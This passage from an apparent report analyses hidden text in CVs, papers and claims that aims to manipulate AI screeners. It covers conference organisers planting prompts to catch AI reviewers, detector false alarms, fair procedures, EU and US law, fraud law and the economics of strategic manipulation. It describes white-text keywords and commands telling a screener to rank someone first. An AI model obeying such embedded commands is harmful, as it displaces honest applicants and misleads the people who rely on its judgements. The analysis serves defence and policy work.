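General rules cover some of this manipulation. Job and grant forms often ask applicants to declare that their information is true. That declaration covers an invented degree in white text but not a bare command to the screener, because a command isn't a factual claim. A university rule against seeking an unfair advantage could cover both, but a student could fairly object that nobody had explained how it applies to ticks or highlights.

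### Organisations that hide text themselves

Some institutions use the same trick to catch misuse of AI. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would subtly alter any review an AI wrote. They identified 506 reviewers who had used AI despite being under Policy A, and a person checked every flagged review to avoid false alarms.

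ICML removed those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers because the person designated to review on each paper's behalf had submitted one of them. For the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML said it was judging only whether people had broken a policy they had agreed to, not their intentions.

By the three questions, this hidden text addresses the judge's AI, and the organisers don't want reviewers to notice it. But it doesn't ask for a favourable verdict, and the organisers gain nothing if one paper succeeds over another. In its 2025 statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts that only detect AI use. The current rules have no such exception and forbid text intended to manipulate a model, so an author would be unwise to rely on the older statement.

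Hidden text planted by an institution can lead to false accusations, as it did at NeurIPS 2026. The conference's organisers hid instructions in papers telling any AI to use telltale phrases. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, saw some of the instructions when he converted PDFs to Word documents. He rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted them, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the accusation only after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit.

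Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer suspects others may have rejected papers without asking. An organisation that plants text should record the exact wording and give it to everyone who handles flagged files. Schools that hide lines in assignment sheets face the same risk, because a student who copies the question into an essay may copy the hidden line too.

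### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 files, of which 1% contain manipulation. It catches 95% of the manipulated files and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

true flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

share of flags that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 99) ≈ 49%

More than half of the people flagged did nothing wrong, because honest files outnumber manipulated ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A flag from this detector wouldn't meet even the ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not".

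The result depends on how common manipulation is.

| Manipulated files among 10,000 | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

Anyone buying a detector therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate on honest files like the ones they screen. The formatting-based hireEZ detector was right far more often than the one in this example, mainly because it wrongly flagged only about 18 CVs in 10,000.

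A human check makes accusations more accurate. If a reviewer clears nine in ten of the 99 false alarms and mistakenly clears one in twenty of the 95 real cases, about 90 real cases and 10 false alarms remain. About nine in ten accusations would then be correct, but about ten honest people would still be accused.

### How honest files come to contain hidden text

Even when a detector correctly flags hidden text, the flag doesn't show who put the text there or why. Several ordinary processes leave text that a reader can't see.

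| Cause | What the reviewer may find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Leftover sample text or keywords in white | Look for the same text and layout in other files, or ask for the template |
| Accessibility text | Descriptions of images or labels for form fields | Read it: it should describe what is on the page |
| Scan made searchable | An invisible copy of all the words on the page | Compare it with the page, allowing for recognition errors |
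| File conversion | Fragments of a watermark or text in the wrong order | Ask for the original file |
| Edits by a recruitment agency or adviser | Added keywords, or contact details that the agency covered up | Compare the agency's version with the applicant's |
| The organisation's own hidden text | The same line in many files | Compare it with the record of planted text |

When a scanner recognises the words on a page, it often stores them as invisible text behind the picture so that people can search and copy them. A detector that treats all invisible text as suspicious would flag every searchable scan made this way.

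Files with identically worded hidden commands may not come from a shared template, because applicants also copy commands from TikTok and Reddit. A template is more likely if the files also share fonts, layout and the position of the hidden text.

The content of the hidden text matters as well. A converter might leave the word "trial" in white at the foot of a page, but it wouldn't produce an instruction for an AI to recommend the candidate. Somebody wrote that instruction, possibly the agency, a friend who helped with the CV or a co-author, so the organisation still has to find out whether the person it is judging knew about it.

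### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to ignore the mark and score a clean copy. This removes the benefit without accusing anybody, and an honest person loses nothing as long as the clean copy contains everything visible on the page. But people who manipulate their files risk nothing, so trying is still worthwhile if the detector misses some files.

Asking for an explanation takes staff time and delays the decision, but it can uncover causes that inspecting the file would not reveal. It is appropriate when hidden text looks deliberate and could have affected the result. The explanation can be false, so the reviewer should ask for something to check it against, such as the version of the CV the applicant sent to the agency.

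Rejecting a flagged file is quick and may deter others. An employer may legitimately care about honesty. Natalie Park, a recruiter at Commercetools, does, but she reads the hidden text before deciding. Automatically rejecting all 194 flagged files in the example would turn away 99 people who had hidden nothing.

A sanction, such as a ban on future applications, a misconduct record or a report to a professional body, goes beyond the decision at hand. It needs the strongest evidence because the person can't escape a mistake by applying elsewhere, especially if organisations share the names of people they sanction. It should also fit the conduct. The Connecticut court, for example, made a litigant file on paper but let his lawsuit continue.

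Organisations that owe people a decision on the merits have less freedom than employers to reject a flagged file. A student's correct answer is still correct if the student hid a command beneath it. The school can mark the clean copy and deal with the command separately, under its misconduct rules. Lowering the mark would mix judgements about the student's knowledge and behaviour, and anyone who later relied on the grade couldn't tell them apart.

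### A fair sequence

1. Before anyone submits a document, publish the rule and tell people that AI will read their files.
2. When a file triggers a flag, keep the original, the detector's finding and the exact input the screener received. Don't let the flag change the score.
3. Score a clean copy. Have a person confirm that it contains everything a reader can see in the original.
4. Have a trained reviewer compare the page with the hidden text and look for innocent causes.
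5. If the text still looks deliberate and the organisation might hold it against the person, show it to them, explain the concern and allow a reasonable time to reply.
6. Have someone decide whether the person probably added the text or knew about it, and write down the reasons.
7. Offer an appeal to somebody who took no part in the decision. If the person clears their name, remove the flag from their record and from any list the organisation shared.

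Scoring the clean copy early leaves fewer flagged files to investigate. If one applicant in five normally passes, and flagged applicants are about as strong as the rest, about 39 of the 194 flagged CVs would still pass. The employer can reject the others on their merits, without accusing them of anything or keeping a misconduct record. Only the 39 need a closer look, and in a typical batch about half of those would be false alarms.

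Suppose an applicant for an IT support job scores 74 against a pass mark of 70. The detector finds two skills in white text, and the clean copy scores 67. A recruitment agency submitted the CV, and the applicant's own version contains no hidden text. The fair result is to use the 67 and raise the hidden text with the agency. She shouldn't benefit from the agency's manipulation, but she has done nothing to justify a mark on her record. If she has the two skills and other applicants may correct their CVs, she should be allowed to correct hers.

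### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many screeners. Those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

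The Act will cover a screener that was already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors often replace a screener's language model, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant design change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make these older systems comply.

The table combines Annex III with the European Commission's examples for hiring, insurance and public benefits. The examples are guidance, not law. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May.

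| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking CVs or scoring applicants' written answers | Yes |
| Organising CVs in a database that recruiters search | No, as a narrow procedural task |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | No, for the same reason |
| Deciding on admission to a school or university, or marking students' work | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
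| Handling health-insurance claims | No |
| Flagging applications for public benefits as possible fraud | Yes, even if a person investigates every flag |

In the last example, the Commission reasons that a flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. It also classes background checks that label job applicants "high risk" as high-risk uses. A manipulation detector that determines which applicants are investigated might therefore count as high-risk too, although the Commission gives no example of one.

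Insurance claims mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. Within insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a claim for a flooded kitchen isn't included. The annex doesn't list research grants either.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what an organisation using a high-risk system will have to do. It must put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Public bodies, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German engineering association.

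Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

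This rule likely covers a system that rejects every flagged CV automatically, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The rule may still apply if a person approves whatever the software suggests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which could include a false record of cheating.

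The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current wording. Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions that don't involve especially sensitive data, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them comment, and offers human review and a way to contest the result.

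### State and city rules in the United States

American rules on AI in hiring come mostly from states and cities and focus on notice and discrimination. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit for automated tools used in hiring or promotion. Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, and it forbids uses that lead to discrimination, according to WashU Law's *Labor*. A bias audit could help reveal whether a screener treats groups differently, but it wouldn't show whether a stamp affects the screener's results.

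Colorado comes closest to giving a wrongly flagged person a remedy. Its new law, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions in employment, education, insurance and several other fields (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

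People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider. The privacy group EPIC points out that the law exempts many industries and lets only the state's attorney general enforce it, so an applicant whose employer ignored a correction couldn't sue under it.

Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that requires employers to notify applicants. California's privacy agency requires businesses to assess the risks before using AI in hiring decisions, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). Legal duties can also fall on recruitment agencies, not only on their clients. StaffingHub, a trade publication, notes that New York City's law applies directly to employment agencies and that California's anti-discrimination rules cover anyone who recruits or screens on an employer's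 behalf.

The federal government has signalled that it wants fewer such laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Several State AI Laws Set to Go Into Effect in 2026* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed a review of state AI rules that conflict with national policy. The review doesn't repeal state laws, so employers still have to comply.

### Whether deceiving a machine can be fraud

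In some countries, a false statement made only to a machine can clearly count as fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, even if no human is involved. The prosecution must also show that the person acted dishonestly, knew the statement was or might be untrue or misleading, and meant to gain money or property or cause somebody else a loss.

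An invented degree in white text could meet that test if the applicant wanted the salary. British courts treat serious lies on CVs as crimes. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), the UK Supreme Court ruled on how much a man should repay after he used false qualifications and experience to get senior jobs. But a list of real skills in white text isn't false. A bare command to rank a candidate first states no fact, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it implies something untrue.

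Ordinary fraud in German law requires deceiving a person, so the legislature added an offence of computer fraud. This offence includes influencing the result of data processing without authorisation, which could describe a hidden command more directly than the English wording does. But it requires financial damage, so it fits a manipulated insurance payout much better than a manipulated exam grade.

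The wire fraud statute, the main US federal law here, has no comparable clause about machines. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences through electronic communications, so it again fits an insurance claim more easily than an essay. Courts have rarely had to apply any of these laws to hidden prompts.

A false "approved" stamp could also be forgery. England's 1981 forgery law treats making a machine respond to a false document as equivalent to making a person accept it. But if the kitchen really flooded and the repairs cost the amount claimed, the insurer might still have to pay. In *Versloot Dredging* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an insurer had to pay a valid claim even though the policyholder had lied in support of it, because the lie made no difference to what the insurer owed.

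## Who bears the cost

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 100 interviews, and that a line of hidden text makes an applicant six times as likely to get one as an honest rival. If a share *f* of the applicants use it, then

honest applicant's chance = 10% ÷ (1 + 5*f*)

and a user's chance is six times as high.

| Share of applicants using the trick | Honest applicant's chance | User's chance | Interviews honest applicants lose |
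|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 57% | about 5 |
| 30% | 4% | 24% | 42 |
| Everyone | – | 10% | 0 |

When ten out of 1,000 applicants use the trick, each one's chance of an interview rises by 47 percentage points, and each of the 990 honest applicants loses about half a point. Nobody would notice a loss that small, but together the honest applicants lose nearly five interviews. Their combined loss peaks when just under 30% of applicants use the trick, then shrinks because fewer honest applicants remain. Once everybody uses it, nobody can safely stop, because a single applicant who didn't use it would have a 1.7% chance of an interview.

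About 1% of CVs contain detectable hidden text, so the second row is the closest to hiring today, though the real advantage is probably much smaller than sixfold wherever screeners remove or ignore the text. The example also assumes that the applicants are equally good, so the employer loses nothing. When they differ, an applicant who manipulates the screener can displace a better one, as some did in the ranking tests in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*.

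In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) proved something similar to the last row for applicants who can raise their scores through effort. If effort is equally hard for everyone, all applicants make the effort, but each has the same chance of a place as if nobody had tried. Effort in their model has some value to the school, unlike hidden text. When one group has better access to resources, competition widens the gap between groups. Choosing partly at random can narrow the gap, but it weakens the intake.

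### Pass marks, claims and lawsuits

An exam with a pass mark doesn't limit how many students can pass, so a student who passes by manipulating the grader doesn't make anyone else fail. The manipulation harms people who rely on the grade. Suppose 600 students deserve to pass and 30 more get through by manipulation. One certificate in 21 is then wrong, and an employer who can't tell which will trust all of them a little less. This makes honest students' certificates less valuable. If the school grades on a curve or gives a scholarship to the top ten, they can also lose a place directly.

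In insurance, the company pays first. If an insurer with 50,000 policyholders overpays 200 claims by $1,450 each, the total is $290,000, or $5.80 per policyholder. The split between higher premiums and lower profit depends on competition between insurers.

Grants usually come from a fixed budget, so, as with interviews, what one applicant gains by manipulation is lost to other applicants. Scientific conferences are similar because they accept a limited share of papers. Liu and colleagues put the acceptance rate at major computer science conferences at about 20%. In a lawsuit, the loss falls on the defendant alone, because whatever the claimant wins through a hidden instruction comes from the defendant.

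### What happens when people adapt to a rule

Computer scientists study this kind of problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their features before Jury judges them, at a cost both players know:

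Contestant's payoff = decision − cost of the change

Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it makes a change only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

In their example, a school has learned that children from homes with many books do better. Parents who hear this can buy books. Suppose the school wants families who would own at least 60 books anyway, and families are willing to buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school requires 60 books, a family with ten can buy 50 and get in. If it requires 110, a family with 60 buys 50 and gets in, while a family with 59 would need 51 and gives up. The school again admits exactly the families it wanted.

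Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a rule almost as accurate as the best possible one for a broad class of cost functions, including any that assign each state its own cost. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable.

For document screeners, the most important assumption is that people must spend money or effort to change the features being scored. Without that, any applicant could reach any pass mark. Adding hidden white text takes almost no effort, and hiding twenty skills takes no more than hiding one. Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. If the trick adds at most five points and the employer raises the mark by five, weak applicants who use it fail again, but so do honest applicants who deserved to pass and cleared the old mark by less than five points. The employer does better to remove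 hidden text before scoring, or to make using it risky through a real chance of being caught.

### The burden on people who deserve to pass

With a bar of 110 books, the school admits the right families, but every deserving family with fewer than 110 has to buy books it doesn't need. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden, meaning the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. They proved that the social burden always rises when an institution becomes more accurate by anticipating manipulation.

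It also rises unequally. If adapting costs one group κ times as much as another, and the two are otherwise alike, then

gap in burden = (κ − 1) × burden on the group with lower costs

Suppose books cost the second group 1.5 times as much as the first. If the average burden on the first group is $200, the second group's is $300. If a higher bar doubles the first group's burden to $400, the second group's rises to $600, and the gap between them grows from $100 to $200.

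Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the lending threshold therefore added a greater burden for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is for a person to raise one.

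The proofs assume that looking better always costs more. Hidden text violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly describe a CV screener under attack. It fits the defences better, because an employer that responds to manipulation by demanding certificates, tests or extra interviews makes acceptance costlier for everyone who deserves it.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied who is wrongly accepted and who is wrongly rejected when everybody faces the same rule but manipulation is harder for some groups than others. In the book example, suppose group A can afford 50 extra books and group B only 20. The right bar is then 110 for A and 80 for B. A compromise of 95 wrongly admits A families who started with 45 to 59 books and wrongly rejects B families who started with 60 to 74. Hu and colleagues proved that under any sensible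 rule, only members of the advantaged group are wrongly accepted and only members of the disadvantaged group are wrongly rejected. The institution can choose how to divide the errors between the two groups.

Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's efforts to adapt can leave that group worse off. In one example, the institution pays about 44% of group B's costs, then raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 because more people can now reach the old one. Some qualified members of B who would have got in without the subsidy are now rejected, and the rest pay more than before. Group A also loses, and only the institution gains. The theorem establishes that such cases exist, not that they are typical, and an institution can avoid them by keeping its threshold unchanged.

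This model's results depend on one group finding manipulation harder than another. White text costs everyone the same amount of money, but people may differ in whether they have heard of it, whether they are willing to use it and how much they would lose if caught. Hu and colleagues count such differences as costs and assume, without measuring, that the differences follow social advantage. The hireEZ data only weakly support extending that assumption to hidden text, since manipulation rates varied little between most groups of applicants.

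### Giving every CV a second chance

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, adapted the theory to applicants who polish their CVs with language models. They divide a CV into fundamental features, such as skills and years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary and grammar. A language model replaces only the style features. Asking for a rewrite is free, so everyone with access does it and submits whichever version would score higher, but one group has a better model than the other.

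Under an ordinary pass mark, qualified applicants who rewrite their CVs with a better language model are accepted at least as often as equally qualified applicants who use a worse one. Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer rewrite every CV with its own model, score both versions, and use the higher score. This helps applicants who used no model the most, while those who already used a good one gain little because a second rewrite changes much less than the first.

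They proved that this never widens the gap between the groups and never lowers the share of qualified people accepted, as long as the employer's best pass mark stays the same. They also tested it on 520 real CVs, using an open-source scoring program that compares words. Half the applicants could use GPT-4o and the other half had no model.

| Job | Qualified applicants accepted, before → after | Gap between the groups, before → after |
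|---|---|---|
| Project manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 percentage points |
| UX designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 percentage points |

The acceptance rates are low because the pass mark was set to keep out nearly everyone unqualified. When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, the gap was already small and the scheme barely changed it.

The scheme depends on the assumption that rewriting leaves the facts unchanged. Hidden keywords break that assumption because the applicant has already changed the apparent facts before the employer's model sees the file. The model might even work the invented skills into the main text, where nobody could tell that they had been hidden in white type. An employer who wants to try the scheme should therefore remove hidden text first.

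### Screeners that already reward presentation

Even when nobody cheats, honest applicants can be at a disadvantage because of how their CVs are presented. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* compared 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations, each with an original CV and up to four rewritten versions that kept the same evidence. In its main comparison, between 28.5% and 45.6% of decisions about which of two candidates was better changed with the presentation, depending on the language-model set-up. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising stronger candidates, giving them the higher score 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions still changed.

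The experiment shows that presentation affects the outcome, but not that polish reliably helps. In one comparison in five, the candidates were equally competent, so a small change in score was enough to change the result, and moving from a tie to a preference counted as a change. A changed decision can also correct an earlier mistake. The experiment also used small, open models and CVs written by programs.

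*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models then scored the same candidates with each letter. On a scale from 1 to 10, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below it. When the screener also had the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

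To see whether such differences could change a shortlist, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters written by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. When everybody used the same writing model, adding the letters pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top half. The worst of the 110 combinations pushed out an extra 1.8, roughly doubling the displacement. Most mismatches did less, but with some screening models the worst case reached 3.2.

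Pagan and colleagues argue that the harm falls on poorer applicants, who can't pay for access to the best models and must run small ones on their own computers. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most people without a subscription would open a free chatbot before they installed a model on a laptop. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered for free when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, came second of the eleven when the screener read only the letter, and close to average when the screener also had the CV.

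People who don't use AI may be worse off. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had models polish the summary section of CVs and told them to keep every qualification, date and job title the same. According to Pagan and colleagues' summary of the results, the screening models preferred their own versions to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time, and applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

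Similarity to the job advert was the most rewarded quality in the letters Pagan and colleagues studied. Applicants seek the same similarity when they paste the advert into a CV in white text. An applicant who repeats the advert's vocabulary in visible text may get much the same benefit without breaking a rule, so removing hidden text leaves part of the advantage in place. An employer can reduce that advantage by comparing screening models before buying one. When the CV was included, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least sensitive to who had written the letter and DeepSeek V3.2 the most.

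Better presentation isn't always a distortion, because it can help a recruiter understand what an applicant did in their last job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites research in which writing assistance increased hiring because it made CVs clearer. Better wording becomes a problem when it raises an applicant's score without giving the employer any more information.

### What the defences cost honest people

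Defences against manipulation also take money and time, and much of that time comes from honest applicants. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants asks each of them to prove one qualification, which takes half an hour. That adds up to 500 hours, and if 1% of applicants are using the trick, 495 of those hours come from people who aren't. If the employer asks only the 100 people chosen for interview, the total falls to 50 hours, and the check still covers everybody who was about to benefit from a false claim.

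Some checks aren't worth having. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that stops requiring a standardised test because it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and improves admissions very little. A screener's owner can apply the same reasoning to a cover letter requirement that no longer helps distinguish applicants.

False alarms affect fewer people but harm each of them more. Each honest person flagged may have to find an old file, write an explanation and wait. The wait can do more harm than the accusation. SocialTalent's *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary* cites Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director, who points out that recruiters often work in batches and stop once they have enough qualified people. If an employer holds a file for a week before clearing it, the interviews may be gone. Employers can prevent this by leaving flagged applicants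 in the queue while someone investigates.

An employer may also give up on written material and go by credentials. Qian and Yu model an employer who can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from things applicants produce, such as cover letters and take-home assignments. Of all the hiring rules the employer could design, they look for the one that maximizes the value of the people hired minus what all applicants spend on inflating their materials. As applicants differ more in how easily they can make their materials look good, the best rule approaches choosing on credentials and work history alone.

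Manipulation of AI screeners hurts people whose ability doesn't show in their credentials. Qian and Yu cite a related model in which AI makes applications less informative, so employers rely more on experience and turn away inexperienced people who would have done well. A cheap extra assessment gives some of them another chance. Qian and Yu themselves propose accepting people with strong credentials without asking for anything more, so that those people don't have to write a letter that won't affect the decision. Some people just below the cut-off could choose to qualify through written work.

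The key assumption is that, among people with similar credentials, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job. That seems reasonable for a surgeon, the paper's example, but less so for a copywriter, whose application is a sample of the work.

### People who are likely to pay more

Evidence that the costs fall unequally is thinner than the theory, and much of what follows is inference from how screeners and defences work.

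Milli and colleagues use second-language writers as a theoretical example. If careless applicants make more grammatical errors, a screener learns to penalize errors, including those that careful applicants make because they are writing in a second language. AI polishing can remove that disadvantage. An employer who treats polished prose as a sign of cheating would therefore hurt these applicants more than most, though this is an inference. They may also find it harder to answer an accusation in writing.

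**Disabled people.** The risks to this group are also inferred. A blind applicant may be more likely than others to use a template with alternative text, and so to trigger a false alarm. A requirement to file on paper, which did little more than inconvenience the plaintiff in Connecticut, could exclude someone who can't handle paper without help. Replacing written applications with timed tests or video interviews would remove the opportunity for white text but create new barriers for some people. Employers should ask disabled applicants to try a new check before introducing it, and offer another way to meet the same requirement.

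**People without advice.** *The new arms race* (2025), from Dartmouth's Guarini School, advises the school's graduate students to work keywords from the job advert into truthful descriptions and use a plain single-column layout, and warns that hidden text can backfire. NYU Tandon's *These algorithms could be getting between you and your next job* gives similar layout advice from the researcher Mona Sloane. Anyone can read these pages, but students with a careers office are more likely to come across them. Milli and colleagues make a comparable point about able students from low-income families, many of whom never apply to selective colleges that would cost them less, apparently because they lack information.

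Someone who learns about screeners from TikTok may learn to hide white text in a CV but never hear how to format it so that a screener reads it correctly. If so, people with less advice would be over-represented among applicants whose honest CVs a screener misreads and among those whom employers catch using white text. This isn't certain, since well-advised applicants hear about the trick too. The easiest response is for employers to publish formatting advice next to the application form, where every applicant will see it.

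### Whether to blame the applicant

The case for applicants starts with how little they know. Sloane says that candidates have neither knowledge nor recourse, and that even recruiters don't know why the software puts one person on page one and another on page ten. SocialTalent argues that candidates who test such a system are behaving rationally, and that its opacity should be blamed first. The recruiter Deepali Vyas doesn't blame candidates either. An Inc. column reposted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) opens with the complaint that hiring systems reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the job.

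Tom Oliver, a young engineer whose hidden line of text was found by a British recruiter, saw nothing wrong with what he had done. He told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that recruiters were using AI instead of reading applications and that an applicant just needs a first chance.

An employer that never reads an application has little reason to complain that the applicant wrote it for a machine. Keeping the rules secret doesn't protect the employer very well. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a secret rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that applicants respond to what they believe the rule is, so an institution that doesn't know what they believe can't predict what they will do.

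But the argument is about the employer, and other applicants lose more. In the opening example, the employer still gets 100 good people to interview. Applicants who cheat take interview places from others who face the same opaque system and have no more recourse than they do. Someone an employer treats badly has a complaint against that employer, but it is hard to see how that gives them a claim on a rival's place.

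Self-defence is a better excuse. When 30% of applicants use the trick, an honest applicant's chance falls from 10% to 4%, and copying the others looks like a way to recover that loss. When 1% use it, the honest applicant loses half a percentage point and would gain 48 points by joining in, so joining in isn't self-defence. Detectable manipulation in hiring is currently closer to 1% than 30%. An applicant who has read that 41% of job seekers do it may sincerely believe they are defending themselves. That makes the act more forgivable, but it still does harm.

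The content of the hidden text also matters. An applicant who repeats real skills in white text because the software can't read a two-column layout is trying to get a correct reading. A rival who loses to that applicant would also have lost if the screener had worked. An applicant who hides a command to be ranked first has no such justification, because they are telling the screener to ignore the comparison altogether.

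Rumage reports that recruiters disapprove of people who try to game the system. Their objection would carry more weight if employers had tested their screeners and told applicants how the screeners work.

An applicant who chooses to hide text in an application should answer for it, but the employer should bear most of the cost of making the trick useless. The employer chose the screener, saves money by using it and is the only one who can test it. It also owes something to the people who were displaced. Merely rejecting the applicant who hid the text gives nothing to the person who lost the place. An employer that discovers hidden text after drawing up its shortlist can rescore the application without it and, if the applicant no longer qualifies, offer the interview to the next person on the corrected list.
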